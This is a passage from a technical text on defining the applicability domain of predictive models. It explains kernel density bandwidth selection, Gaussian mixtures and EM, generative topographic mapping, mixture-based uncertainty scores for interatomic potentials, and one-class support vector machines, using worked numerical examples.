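If one could draw many training sets and average their estimates, the result would be the true density blurred by the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel and a small bandwidth, the blurring changes the density at q by about

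(h²/2) × (the sum of the second derivatives of p at q).

This bias makes a KDE underestimate the density at peaks and overestimate it in valleys and tails. For a feature with a standard normal distribution, the average estimate is a normal density with variance 1 + h². At bandwidth 1, the average estimate is 0.28 at the centre instead of 0.40, and 0.030 three standard deviations out instead of 0.0044, nearly seven times the true value.

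A smaller bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer training points under each bump. The variance of the estimate from one training set to another is about

p(q) / (n hᵈ (4π)^(d/2)).

Halving the bandwidth doubles the variance of the estimate with one feature and multiplies it by 32 with five. The noise is largest relative to the density p where p is low, which is where the cut-off of a domain rule usually lies.

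Adding the squared bias to the variance, integrating over feature space and minimising over h gives the best bandwidth for the density as a whole:

h = [d (4π)^(−d/2) / (nB)]^(1/(d + 4)),

where B is the integral of the squared sum of second derivatives. The integrated squared error then falls in proportion to n^(−4/(d + 4)), a rate that worsens as features are added. The difficulty is that B depends on the unknown density, and the selection rules differ mainly in how they get around this.

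### Rules for choosing the bandwidth

The simplest rules assume a normal distribution. With one feature, the best bandwidth is then 1.06 s n^(−1/5), where s is now the feature's standard deviation. Scott's rule drops the constant and extends to several features: h = s n^(−1/(d + 4)). Silverman's rule of thumb, which *Construction Safety Risk Modeling and Simulation* (2016) writes out for one feature, adds some protection against outliers:

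h = 0.9 × min(s, IQR/1.34) × n^(−1/5),

where IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data.

In the five-point example, the standard deviation s is 3.54 and the interquartile range is 2. Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 2.56 and Silverman's gives 0.97. These two standard defaults rank the queries 7 and 10.5 in opposite orders of familiarity. The bandwidths differ partly because the point at 10 inflates the standard deviation but not the interquartile range.

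Both rules tend to choose too large a bandwidth when the data form several clusters, because their measure of spread includes the distance between clusters. *Kernel Density Estimation by Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes them as fast but prone to oversmoothing structured densities. *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* (2025) reports the same tendency for a normal-based rule on data with two features.

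Plug-in methods estimate B from the data. They compute a first KDE with a pilot bandwidth, measure its curvature and put the result into the formula. *Kernel Density Estimation and Convolution Revisited* (2025) notes that the 1991 version by Sheather and Jones is generally recommended. This version handles data with several clusters better than a normal-based rule does, but its result can depend on the choice of pilot bandwidth.

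Cross-validation makes no use of B. It scores each training point with an estimate built from the others:

f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (1/((n − 1)hᵈ)) Σ K((xᵢ − xⱼ)/h), summed over all j other than i.

Leave-one-out likelihood picks the bandwidth that maximises Σ ln f₋ᵢ(xᵢ). Leaving the point out is essential, since otherwise the likelihood grows without limit as h shrinks and each bump becomes a spike on its own training point. Least-squares cross-validation instead minimises

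∫ f² − (2/n) Σ f₋ᵢ(xᵢ),

which estimates the integrated squared error up to a constant.

The likelihood is very sensitive to isolated points. In the example it selects a bandwidth of about 3.8, because with a small bandwidth the other four points give the point at 10 almost no density. Without that point it selects about 1.5. The problem is worse with a bounded kernel. An Epanechnikov bandwidth of 6 or less gives the point at 10 a leave-one-out density of zero, and the logarithm of zero rules that bandwidth out. Liang and Du (2026) avoid this problem in *Amortized Bandwidth Learning for Kernel Density Estimation under Logarithmic Score* by restricting the score to a bounded interval of practical interest.

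Small samples can also cause the opposite error, a bandwidth that is far too small. Liang and Du compared Silverman's rule, the Sheather–Jones method and least-squares cross-validation on normal samples, with 30,000 test samples at each size. All three did poorly in very small samples, apparently because a few points that fall close together by chance can produce this error. Liang and Du also trained a small neural network on simulated samples to predict a good bandwidth, and it beat all three methods at every size shown. However, the network handles only one feature, and most domain rules need several.

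Another shortcut is to set the bandwidth from distances between neighbours. The function estimate_bandwidth in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, averages the distance from each training point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k defaults to 30% of the n training points. Schultz and colleagues used this function because it is automatic and simple, but they acknowledge that careful tuning might do better. Since k grows with n, the bandwidth does not shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so the bias never disappears. The default can also make the bandwidth too wide for clustered data. If the data form five equal clusters, each holds only 20% of the points, so the k-th neighbour always lies in another cluster and the bumps are wide enough to reach across the gaps.

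A single bandwidth also struggles when some regions are much denser than others. Adaptive estimates give each training point its own bandwidth,

hᵢ = h × (g(xᵢ)/G)^(−α),

where g is a pilot density estimate, G is its geometric mean over the training points and α is often ½. Bumps become narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones. *Seeking Spinning Subpopulations of Black Hole Binaries via Iterative Density Estimation* (2025) uses this approach because the density of observed black-hole pairs varies by orders of magnitude, and chooses both α and a bandwidth for each feature by cross-validated likelihood. The result still depends on the pilot estimate. According to *Bandwidth selection for kernel estimation in mixed multi-dimensional spaces* (2007), the initial bandwidth is hard to determine for data with several clusters and several features.

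Adaptive bandwidths give the widest bumps to the most isolated points, which is awkward for a domain rule. In the example, a pilot bandwidth of 1 with h = 1 and α = ½ widens the bump at 10 to 1.33 and triples the density at the query 7, from 0.0018 to 0.0056. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, borrow the idea of local widths but give outliers narrow ones. Each training point gets a radius equal to its average distance to the training points in its neighbourhood, and a point with no neighbours gets the smallest radius in the set. The rule accepts a query if it falls within the radius of at least one training point. With k = 2, it accepts 2.5 and 10.5 and refuses 7. They found that the choice of k matters little unless k is very small, and suggest setting it to about n^(1/3).

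The width can also depend on the query instead of the training point. If h is the distance r from the query to its k-th nearest training point and the bump is flat, the estimate is k/(nVrᵈ), where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking queries from highest to lowest estimate therefore gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest r.

With several features, the bumps can be ellipses instead of circles. A symmetric matrix H then replaces the single bandwidth:

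f(q) = (1/n) |H|^(−1/2) Σᵢ K(H^(−1/2)(q − xᵢ)).

A full bandwidth matrix has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, or 15 for five features, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred points. A common shortcut is to give every bump the shape of the training covariance and choose only its size. This works well for a single elongated cloud, but if the data form two separate clusters, it stretches the bumps along the line between them and into the gap. As the bumps grow, the ranking of points by density approaches their ranking by Mahalanobis distance.

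No rule for choosing a bandwidth is reliable enough to justify using only one. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (2024) cites several papers that recommend computing estimates at a range of bandwidths. For an applicability domain, doing so shows which decisions depend on the bandwidth. In the example, 2.5 has the highest density at all three bandwidths in the table, but the order of 7 and 10.5 is too sensitive to the bandwidth to rely on.

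### Choosing a bandwidth for the boundary

All these rules are designed to estimate the whole density well, but a domain rule needs only the boundary, which can be right even when the density estimate is badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 training inputs with one feature form two equal clusters, each normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their centres are 10 apart. Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 1.26, far too large for such narrow clusters. The average estimate at each centre is 0.15, when the true density is 0.40. But a cut-off that refuses 5% of queries from the training distribution accepts everything within about 0.98 of either centre, which is almost exactly the true 95% region. The large bandwidth lowers and widens both estimated peaks equally, so the ranking of points by density is nearly unchanged.

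The error matters when one cluster has 90% of the points and the other 10%. The true 95% region then extends 2.3 standard deviations from the centre of the large cluster and 1.0 from the centre of the small one. With Scott's bandwidth, now 0.76, the estimated region extends 3.9 and 0.7 standard deviations from those centres. The rule still refuses 5% of ordinary queries overall, but it accepts very unusual queries near the large cluster and refuses half of the small cluster's members.

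The best bandwidth for estimating the density can also be too small for estimating the boundary. Samworth and Wand (2010), in *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation*, drew samples of 1,000 from a broad normal distribution with a narrow spike in the middle. The spike has a tenth of the broad part's standard deviation and a third of the probability. To keep the integrated squared error low, the bandwidth must be small enough to follow the spike, which makes the estimate wiggly everywhere else. But the spike lies well inside the region containing 80% of the distribution, so its exact height doesn't affect the boundary, and a considerably larger bandwidth estimates the boundary best.

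Samworth and Wand show that, with one feature, the best bandwidth for the boundary still shrinks as n^(−1/5), with a multiplier that depends on the slope and curvature of the density where it crosses the cut-off. Their method estimates these from pilot KDEs, then chooses the bandwidth that minimises the expected probability of the points that the estimated region wrongly includes or leaves out. With samples of 1,000, it did better than least-squares cross-validation on the five simpler test densities and worse on the five more intricate ones. With samples of 100,000 it was better overall, so the method may need more data than most chemical training sets contain.

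Doss and Weng (2018), in *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimators of multivariate level sets*, extended the approach to several features and provided software for two. On samples of 2,000 from 13 densities, their bandwidth beat least-squares cross-validation for 12 densities when the target was the region containing 80% of the distribution, for 8 when it was the 50% region, and for 8 when it was the 20% region. On a two-feature version of the spiked density, cross-validation broke the region into many spurious islands. A domain rule with such islands would accept one molecule and arbitrarily refuse a near-identical one. Neither simulation study tested the 95% region that domain rules commonly use, which has even fewer training points near its boundary.

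Doss and Weng also used their bandwidth to detect forged banknotes from two combinations of four image features. A region meant to contain 90% of genuine notes excluded 4% of the genuine notes in the test set and 61% of the forgeries. On a breast cancer data set, a region fitted to benign cases excluded 9% of the benign test cases and 99% of the malignant ones. A well-chosen bandwidth helps draw the boundary of the familiar class, but it cannot separate unfamiliar cases that overlap that class in the chosen features.

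### Training points count themselves

When the cut-off comes from training scores, the bias from each point's own bump can be severe. At bandwidth 1, the density at the training point 10 is 0.080, and the other four points together contribute about a billionth. If this lowest training score is the cut-off, the rule rejects the query at 10.5, whose density is 0.070, and accepts almost nothing near 10 except an exact copy of the training point.

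The self-contribution is K(0)/(nhᵈ) for every training point, and a new query gets no such bonus. The remedy is to use the leave-one-out density, which does not require fitting the model n times:

f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = [n f(xᵢ) − K(0)/hᵈ] / (n − 1).

The correction lowers the scores of training points 1, 2, 3 and 4 from 0.140, 0.187, 0.187 and 0.140 to 0.075, 0.134, 0.134 and 0.075. The score at 10 drops to about 0.0000000015. The correction removes the bias, but if the lowest score is still the cut-off, the isolated point at 10 makes it so low that the rule now accepts all three queries, including the one at 7.

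The size of the error depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs from a standard normal distribution and the bandwidth follows Scott's rule. With two features, a cut-off at the 5th percentile of the uncorrected scores rejects about 6% of new queries from the same distribution, close to the intended 5%. With five features, it rejects roughly 30%, because the bandwidth is 0.46 and each training point's own bump adds 0.00047 to its score, about seven times the average estimate of 0.000065 at the edge of the true 95% region.

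Leave-one-out scores can still be slightly too favourable if the same points were used to choose the bandwidth. Held-out points used neither to fit the density nor to choose the bandwidth avoid this problem too. Schultz and colleagues also set their cut-offs from held-out data. They divide each density by the highest density at any training point, which includes the contribution of that point's own kernel, but this rescales all query scores equally and so cannot change their ranking.

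### Computing cost and software

Direct evaluation computes the kernel once for every pair of query and training points. This takes negligible time for the 378 chemicals in the fish model but becomes noticeably slow with tens of thousands of points. Epstein and colleagues timed 4,096 queries against 32,768 training points with 16 features. scikit-learn took about eight seconds, while PyKeOps, a library for such sums on graphics processors, took about four milliseconds. Leave-one-out selection is slower because it compares all pairs of training points again for each candidate bandwidth.

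Several methods avoid computing the full sum. Some use tree structures to group nearby training points and skip groups too far away to matter, which works especially well with bounded kernels. Another method counts the training points in each cell of a regular grid, then uses the fast Fourier transform to smooth the counts with the kernel. For n training points and m grid points, *Symbolic Density Estimation* (2026) gives the amount of computation as proportional to n log n + m log m instead of nm. The grid becomes too large with more than a few features, since 100 steps along each of five features make 10 billion grid points.

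The main Python packages differ in ways that change the density estimate. SciPy's gaussian_kde gives the bumps the shape of the training covariance and uses Scott's rule by default. It fails if one feature is an exact linear combination of others. KernelDensity in scikit-learn offers several kernels and returns the logarithm of the density, but it uses one bandwidth for all features, with a default of 1. Its "scott" option computes only n^(−1/(d + 4)) and ignores the spread of the data, so the features need to be standardised first. With one feature, the "silverman" option in both libraries uses the constant 1.06 and no interquartile range, unlike the rule of thumb given above. For the five-point example, SciPy returns 2.71 instead of 0.97.

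In R, the ks package selects full bandwidth matrices, hdrcde contains Samworth and Wand's method for one feature, and lsbs contains Doss and Weng's method for two. Chemists and materials scientists can also use MAST-ML, which includes the KDE method of Schultz and colleagues, or Ambit Discovery, which *FLiP-Z by Zimeck* used for its domain check. A molecule passes Ambit Discovery's density test if the estimated density reaches a set minimum.

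## Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the training data with a few normal distributions, each wide enough to cover many training points. With M components, the density at a query q is

p(q) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(q; μⱼ, Sⱼ), summed over j = 1 to M,

where the weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and N is the normal density with mean μⱼ and covariance Sⱼ:

N(q; μ, S) = (2π)^(−d/2) |S|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (q − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (q − μ)).

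With one component, the best-fitting mean and covariance are those of the training data. The logarithm of the density is then a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so a density cut-off is equivalent to a Mahalanobis cut-off. At the other extreme, a mixture with one component centred on each of the n training points, each with weight 1/n and variance h² in every direction, is exactly a Gaussian KDE with bandwidth h. Between these extremes, the number of components controls how smooth the density is, much as the bandwidth does in a KDE.

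A fitted mixture also takes little compute to use, because scoring a query requires M evaluations instead of n. The user no longer needs the training data.

### Expectation-maximization

The usual fit maximises the log likelihood, Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ). This would be easy if each training point were labelled with its component, because each component would then take the mean and covariance of its own points. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm replaces the missing labels with probabilities and alternates between two steps.

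The expectation step computes the responsibility of component j for point i, which is the probability that the point came from that component under the current fit:

rᵢⱼ = wⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) / p(xᵢ).

The maximization step refits each component, counting each point in proportion to its responsibility. With nⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ,

wⱼ = nⱼ/n, μⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ xᵢ, Sⱼ = (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ (xᵢ − μⱼ)(xᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ.

No round can lower the likelihood. For any responsibilities that add up to 1 at each point,

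ln p(xᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ln(wⱼ N(xᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ)/rᵢⱼ),

and the two sides are equal when the responsibilities come from the expectation step. The maximization step then raises the right-hand side as far as it will go, and the left-hand side has to rise at least as much.

A mixture fitted to the training inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 might start with two equally weighted components at 3 and 8, each with variance 4. The component at 8 has responsibility 0.996 for the point at 10, 0.13 for the point at 4 and less for the others. After one round of updates, the means are 2.45 and 8.97, and the weights are 0.76 and 0.24. The first component is moving towards the cluster from 1 to 4 and the second towards the point at 10.

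### The degenerate fit

The variance of the second component starts at 4 and becomes 5.6, 1.8 and 0.003 in the first three rounds. It then reaches zero, and the calculation fails.

This results from the likelihood itself, not from a programming error. Once the second component is centered on the point at 10, its density there is proportional to 1/s, where s is its standard deviation. Each tenfold reduction in s adds 2.3 to the log likelihood, without limit, because the first component keeps the density at the other four points well above zero. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and a narrow enough spike on any single training point has a higher likelihood than any sensible fit.

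The simplest remedy is a floor on the variance. With a floor of 0.25, the fit converges to one component with mean 2.5, variance 1.25 and weight 0.8, and another with mean 10, variance 0.25 and weight 0.2. The table compares this mixture with a single normal distribution and with the KDE from the previous section.

| Fit | Query 2.5 | Query 7 | Query 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
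| Two components, variance floor 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00009 | 0.097 |
| Five equal components on the points, variance 1 (KDE) | 0.193 | 0.0018 | 0.070 |

The order of 7 and 10.5 reverses between one component and two, as it did when the bandwidth changed.

Even with the floor, the fitted density at the lone point is 0.16, higher than the 0.12 at the points 1 and 4. An input that might be a recording error therefore looks more typical than half of the main cluster, and the height of its peak depends entirely on the floor. The mixture class in scikit-learn adds only one millionth to each variance by default. That usually keeps the software running, but in this example it would give a density of about 80 at 10 and zero at 10.5. Before using a mixture as a domain rule, it is worth checking how many training points each component is responsible for, and merging or removing components that have only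 a handful.

### How many components, and what shape

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges each extra parameter a fixed price:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of free parameters and L is the maximised likelihood. The user fits mixtures of several sizes and keeps the one with the lowest value. In the example with a floor of 0.25, BIC is 28.9 for one component, 25.7 for two and about 30 for three, so it selects two. But the penalty is finite and the gain from a spike is not. With a floor of one millionth, BIC falls to −21 for five components, one on each point.

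Held-out likelihood, the likelihood of points left out of the fit, guards against this, as it does when choosing a bandwidth, because a spike on one training point does not raise the density at the points left out. In the example, leave-one-out likelihood selects a single component, because two components fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the point at 10 an even smaller density than one component does. The models selected by BIC and by held-out likelihood therefore differ on whether 7 or 10.5 is the more familiar query. Five points are far too few to settle which is right, but the same question arises when a real training set contains a small family of unusual molecules.

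The covariances usually account for most of the parameters. A full covariance lets each component stretch in any direction. A diagonal covariance allows a different width for each feature but no correlation within a component, and a spherical covariance has a single width. Components can also share one full covariance. The table gives the number of free parameters in a five-component mixture, including the means and weights.

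| Covariance | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Full, one per component | 329 | 25,754 |
| Full, shared | 109 | 5,554 |
| Diagonal | 104 | 1,004 |
| Spherical | 59 | 509 |

A component with a full covariance needs more than d training points, where d is the number of features. Otherwise it is flat in some direction and the likelihood is infinite. With 100 features, even 100 training points per component are too few. Simpler covariances avoid this problem but require more components to fit data with correlated features.

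### Starting values

EM increases the likelihood from its starting point and can stop at a poor local maximum. Suppose one feature has three equal clusters, centred at 0, 10 and 100, each with a standard deviation of 1. If two of three components start in the cluster at 100, both stay there, and the third covers the other two clusters with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.1. The density is then 0.052 in the empty gap at 5, higher than the 0.032 at the cluster centres 0 and 10. A fit with one component per cluster gives a density of 0.000001 at 5 and 0.133 at the two centres.

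The usual precaution is to start from k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Since k-means can get stuck too, it is sensible to run the whole fit from several random starts, discard any fits with spikes, and keep the one with the highest likelihood. By default, scikit-learn uses only one start.

### Curved data

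Ellipses fit curved data poorly. One example is the earlier ring of training inputs, which has inner and outer radii of 0.9 and 1.1 and a true density of 0.80. A good fit would roughly divide the ring into equal arcs and give each component the mean and covariance of one arc.

| Components | Parameters | Density at the empty centre | Density along the middle of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
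| 2 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| 4 | 23 | practically zero | 0.07 to 0.63 |
| 8 | 47 | practically zero | 0.46 to 1.37 |

When a Gaussian mixture is fitted to data on a ring, a single component gives the highest density at the empty centre. With two components, the density at the centre is still higher than on parts of the ring. Four components make the density at the centre low, but the density along the ring varies ninefold, so a cut-off would reject good queries near the joins between components. Eight components reduce this variation to threefold. A curved surface in ten features would need many more components, each with its own covariance to estimate.

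### Generative topographic mapping

Chemists have a mixture designed for curved data. Generative topographic mapping (GTM) places the component centres on a flexible two-dimensional sheet that bends through feature space. Ovchinnikova, Bykov and colleagues (2014), in *Supervised extensions of chemography approaches*, give its equations. A regular grid of K nodes xᵢ covers a flat map, and the function y(x) = Wφ(x) sends each node to a point in feature space, where φ is a fixed set of smooth bumps on the map and W is a table of adjustable weights. Each node carries a spherical normal distribution with the same variance, 1/β, and the same weight, 1/K. The density at a molecule with descriptors t is therefore

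p(t) = (1/K) Σᵢ (β/2π)^(D/2) exp(−½β ‖t − y(xᵢ)‖²),

with D descriptors. EM fits W and β to maximise the likelihood.

Because neighbouring nodes must stay neighbours, the centres cannot move to individual points as easily as in an unconstrained mixture. The number of parameters depends on the size of W, not on the number of nodes, and the single shared variance cannot collapse onto one training point because it must also fit the others. The drawback is that the data must lie near a two-dimensional sheet, with about the same scatter everywhere.

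Chemists mostly use GTM to draw maps of molecules, but ln p(t) is also a ready-made domain score. Its value is clearest when GTM serves as a classifier. Ovchinnikova and colleagues describe fitting a separate map to each class, such as mutagenic and non-mutagenic compounds, and combining them with Bayes' theorem:

P(class | t) = p(t | class) P(class) / p(t).

Dividing by p(t) makes the class probabilities add up to 1, but it also removes the evidence that a molecule is unfamiliar. Suppose a molecule's density is 10⁻¹² under one class and 10⁻¹⁵ under the other, and the classes are equally common. The classifier gives the first class a probability of 99.9%, although the molecule may be far from both. If typical training molecules had much higher values of p(t), this molecule's value of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ would indicate that it is unfamiliar.

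Ovchinnikova and colleagues modelled mutagenicity, carcinogenicity, acute toxicity and phospholipidosis (a build-up of fats in cells). They set the domain of these models with a weighted distance to the centre of the data and with the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. They did not test p(t) for this purpose, so the case for the GTM likelihood as a domain score rests on its construction rather than on their results.

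### A mixture on a neural network's features

Researchers have tested Gaussian mixtures more directly on interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. A neural network can replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations in a simulation, but the simulation may drift into arrangements of atoms unlike any in the training data. Researchers commonly guard against this by training several networks separately, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement between their predictions as a warning.

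In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) tried to get the same warning from one network. They trained it on 50 or 100 arrangements of a flexible drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin. For every atom in the training set, they took the 8 or 16 numbers the network computes just before its energy prediction. They fitted a Gaussian mixture with full covariances to these numbers, using k-means to initialize the fit and BIC to choose the number of components. A new atom's score is −ln p, where p is its density under the mixture, so a high score means an unfamiliar atom.

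The score correlated modestly with the force error on arrangements sampled at up to 1,200 kelvin, about as well as the disagreement among ten networks did, but neither was precise. Catching nearly all the large errors with few false alarms required a cut-off so low that it flagged most arrangements.

Zhu and colleagues also used the scores to choose new training data. They started with 50 arrangements, added the 50 that contained the highest-scoring atoms, and retrained the network. On three test sets covering a wide range of molecular shapes, its average force error was 17%, 26% and 40% lower than that of a network given 50 random additions. Choosing the additions with a standard ensemble reduced the error by 22%, 26% and 32% relative to the ensemble's own random baseline. No method improved much on random choice on the test sets sampled at 300 to 1,200 kelvin, so the benefit appeared only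 where the queries were really unlike the training data.

Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, also found that the mixture's performance depended on the queries. They fitted mixtures to 128 learned features and compared them with ensembles and two other methods. On ten small molecules, with test data from the same simulations as the training data, the mixture had the worst average on every measure, though within the error bars of the others. On ammonia, they trained on 78 low-energy shapes and tested on 200 with energies up to twenty times the highest in training. The mixture and the ensemble ranked these errors best. After two rounds of adding shapes that the mixture scored as unfamiliar, the share of simulations that stayed stable rose 52 percentage points from 33%, compared with 30 to 40 points for the other methods.

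A mixture score is not in units of error. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024), a review, notes that the score need not scale with the error, so turning it into an error estimate usually requires recalibrating it on measured errors.

Density can also be the wrong thing to take from a mixture. For component j,

−2 ln(wⱼ N(q; μⱼ, Sⱼ)) = Dⱼ² + ln|Sⱼ| − 2 ln wⱼ + d ln 2π,

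where Dⱼ is the Mahalanobis distance from q to that component. The middle terms penalise components that are broad or rare, so a single density cut-off concentrates its false rejections there. In the earlier example of two equally wide clusters with 90% and 10% of the points, the best density rule refuses about a third of the small cluster. A separate cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations for each cluster refuses 5% of both. The accepted region is then about a fifth longer.

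Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, divide the training atoms of each chemical element into clusters with k-means instead of expectation-maximization (EM). If a cluster has too few atoms to estimate a covariance, they merge it with a neighbour. A new atom's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, divided by a cut-off taken from that cluster's training distances. In their tests, the rank correlation between score and force error was highest with four or eight clusters per element and lower with sixteen.

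One potential was trained on a large materials data set and tested on a second set with many unfamiliar structures. Its average force error was 0.123 eV/Å for atoms inside the boundary and 8.4 eV/Å for those outside. The boundary excluded 28.9% of the atoms in the second set, and 3.0% after the potential was trained on both sets. In a controlled comparison on the second set, an ensemble of three networks ranked errors better than the cluster score did, with a rank correlation with the force error of 0.80 against 0.62. The cluster score typically adds only a few per cent to the computation needed for a simulation, while the ensemble triples it.

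Results are much weaker for networks that predict a property of a whole crystal. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) withheld one kind of material at a time, such as oxides or cubic crystals, and tested whether a score could separate the withheld materials from familiar ones. A Mahalanobis score from a mixture with up to 128 components, chosen by BIC, had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.513 over 264 settings, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A classifier trained on the correct labels averaged only 0.543 from the same features, so the mixture was not the main cause of the poor result. In 111 of the settings, the network predicted the withheld materials at least as well as the familiar ones. The mixture score was more useful for finding large errors. Refusing materials in order of score, worst first, gave on average 34% of the improvement over random refusal that perfect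 knowledge of the errors would have given.

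## One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) learns the boundary of the familiar region directly instead of thresholding a density estimate. Like a KDE, it adds up bumps centred on the training points and accepts a query if the sum reaches a threshold. It differs in giving the bumps unequal weights, which an optimisation chooses together with the threshold.

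*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* traces the idea to Vapnik and Lerner, who in 1963 described a set of points by a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that separates them from the origin. Their method allowed only flat boundaries and did not account for outliers. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) fully describe a method that removes both limits.

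### The kernel idea

A kernel, in this setting, is a similarity function k(x, x′) that equals the dot product of two longer vectors computed from the inputs:

k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′).

With one feature, for example, (1 + xx′)² expands to 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², which is the dot product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x′, x′²). A flat boundary in those three coordinates is a quadratic condition on x, so the accepted values of x can form an interval, with the values on either side rejected. An algorithm that uses the data only through dot products can use k without computing φ. The literature usually calls the space of φ a feature space too, but "kernel space" avoids confusion with the space of the original features.

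The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²),

which is the Gaussian bump of a KDE without its normalising constant. Its φ has infinitely many coordinates, but the geometry is simple. Since k(x, x) = 1, every input lands on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, and since k is always positive, any two inputs are less than a right angle apart. A hyperplane can therefore always separate the training points from the origin, and it cuts a cap off the sphere. In the original features, that cap can be a curved region or several separate pieces.

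The kernel in a one-class support vector machine must be positive semi-definite, meaning that the matrix of kernel values for any set of points has no negative eigenvalues. Some kernels that work in a KDE, such as the Epanechnikov kernel, don't meet this condition.

### The optimisation problem

For n training points, the one-class SVM looks for a direction w, an offset ρ and a slack ξᵢ for each point that

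minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ,

subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The hyperplane consists of all points with w · φ = ρ, and its distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖. Minimizing the terms ½‖w‖² and −ρ together moves the hyperplane away from the origin, which shrinks the cap. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which training point i falls short of the hyperplane, and the setting ν (nu), between 0 and 1, determines how heavily these shortfalls count.

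To solve the problem, attach a multiplier αᵢ to each constraint on w · φ(xᵢ) and a multiplier βᵢ to each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0, and set the derivatives to zero. This gives

w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), Σ αᵢ = 1, αᵢ + βᵢ = 1/(νn).

Substituting these back leaves the dual problem, in which only kernel values appear:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The score of a query is

s(q) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, q),

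and the rule accepts q if s(q) ≥ ρ. A training point with zero weight lies inside the region or on its edge and does not affect the score of any query. The others are the support vectors. Those with a weight strictly between zero and the cap 1/(νn) lie exactly on the boundary, so the score at any one of them gives ρ. A point outside the boundary always has the full weight 1/(νn).

### What nu controls

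The weights add up to 1 and each point outside has weight 1/(νn), so at most νn points can lie outside. No weight exceeds 1/(νn), so at least νn points must have nonzero weight for the total to reach 1. Nu is therefore an upper bound on the share of training points outside and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* adds that both shares converge to nu as the data accumulate, provided the distribution produces no exact repeats and the kernel is smooth.

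With finite data, the share of points outside the boundary and the share that are support vectors can differ considerably. In a two-feature illustration from the same paper, with nu = 0.1, 3% of the points were outside and 24% were support vectors. In another, with nu = 0.5 and a narrower kernel, the shares were 38% and 65%.

Neither share is the false rejection rate for new queries. Removing a training point with zero weight and refitting with the same cap leaves the rule unchanged, so the rule still accepts that point. The share of support vectors is therefore an upper limit on the leave-one-out rejection rate, which is the share of training points that would be rejected if each were left out in turn. In the illustration with nu = 0.1, that rate could be as high as 24%. The paper's error bounds also allow for a higher rejection rate on new data than on the training data, and the paper recommends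 a threshold somewhat below ρ for new data.

The cap on the weights also limits the influence of outliers. A point outside the boundary has weight 1/(νn) however far away it is, and moving it slightly in the direction of w leaves the hyperplane unchanged.

### The enclosing sphere

Tax and Duin approached the same task with a sphere instead of a hyperplane. Their support vector data description, published in full in 2004, finds the smallest sphere in kernel space that holds most of the training points. With centre a and radius R, and with the penalty written in terms of nu, it

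minimises R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The dual has the same constraints on the weights as before, but it maximises

Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The centre is Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and the squared distance from a query to the centre is

k(q, q) − 2 Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, q) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

If k(x, x) is the same for every input, as with the Gaussian kernel, the first sum in the dual is constant. Both methods then find the same weights, and they accept the same queries because the squared distance falls as s(q) rises. In feature space, the inputs lie on a sphere around the origin, and a second sphere cuts the same kind of cap from it as a hyperplane does.

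With other kernels, the sphere and the hyperplane can give very different rules. For example, suppose the kernel is the plain product k(x, x′) = xx′, the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and nu = 0.2. The enclosing sphere is the interval from 1 to 10, so its rule rejects any query above 10. The hyperplane is the single point 1, with the origin on the rejected side, so its rule accepts every query from 1 upwards, including 1,000.

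### From a density estimate to a boundary

At nu = 1 the cap on each weight is 1/n. The weights must add up to 1, so every one of them equals 1/n, and with d features the Gaussian score is

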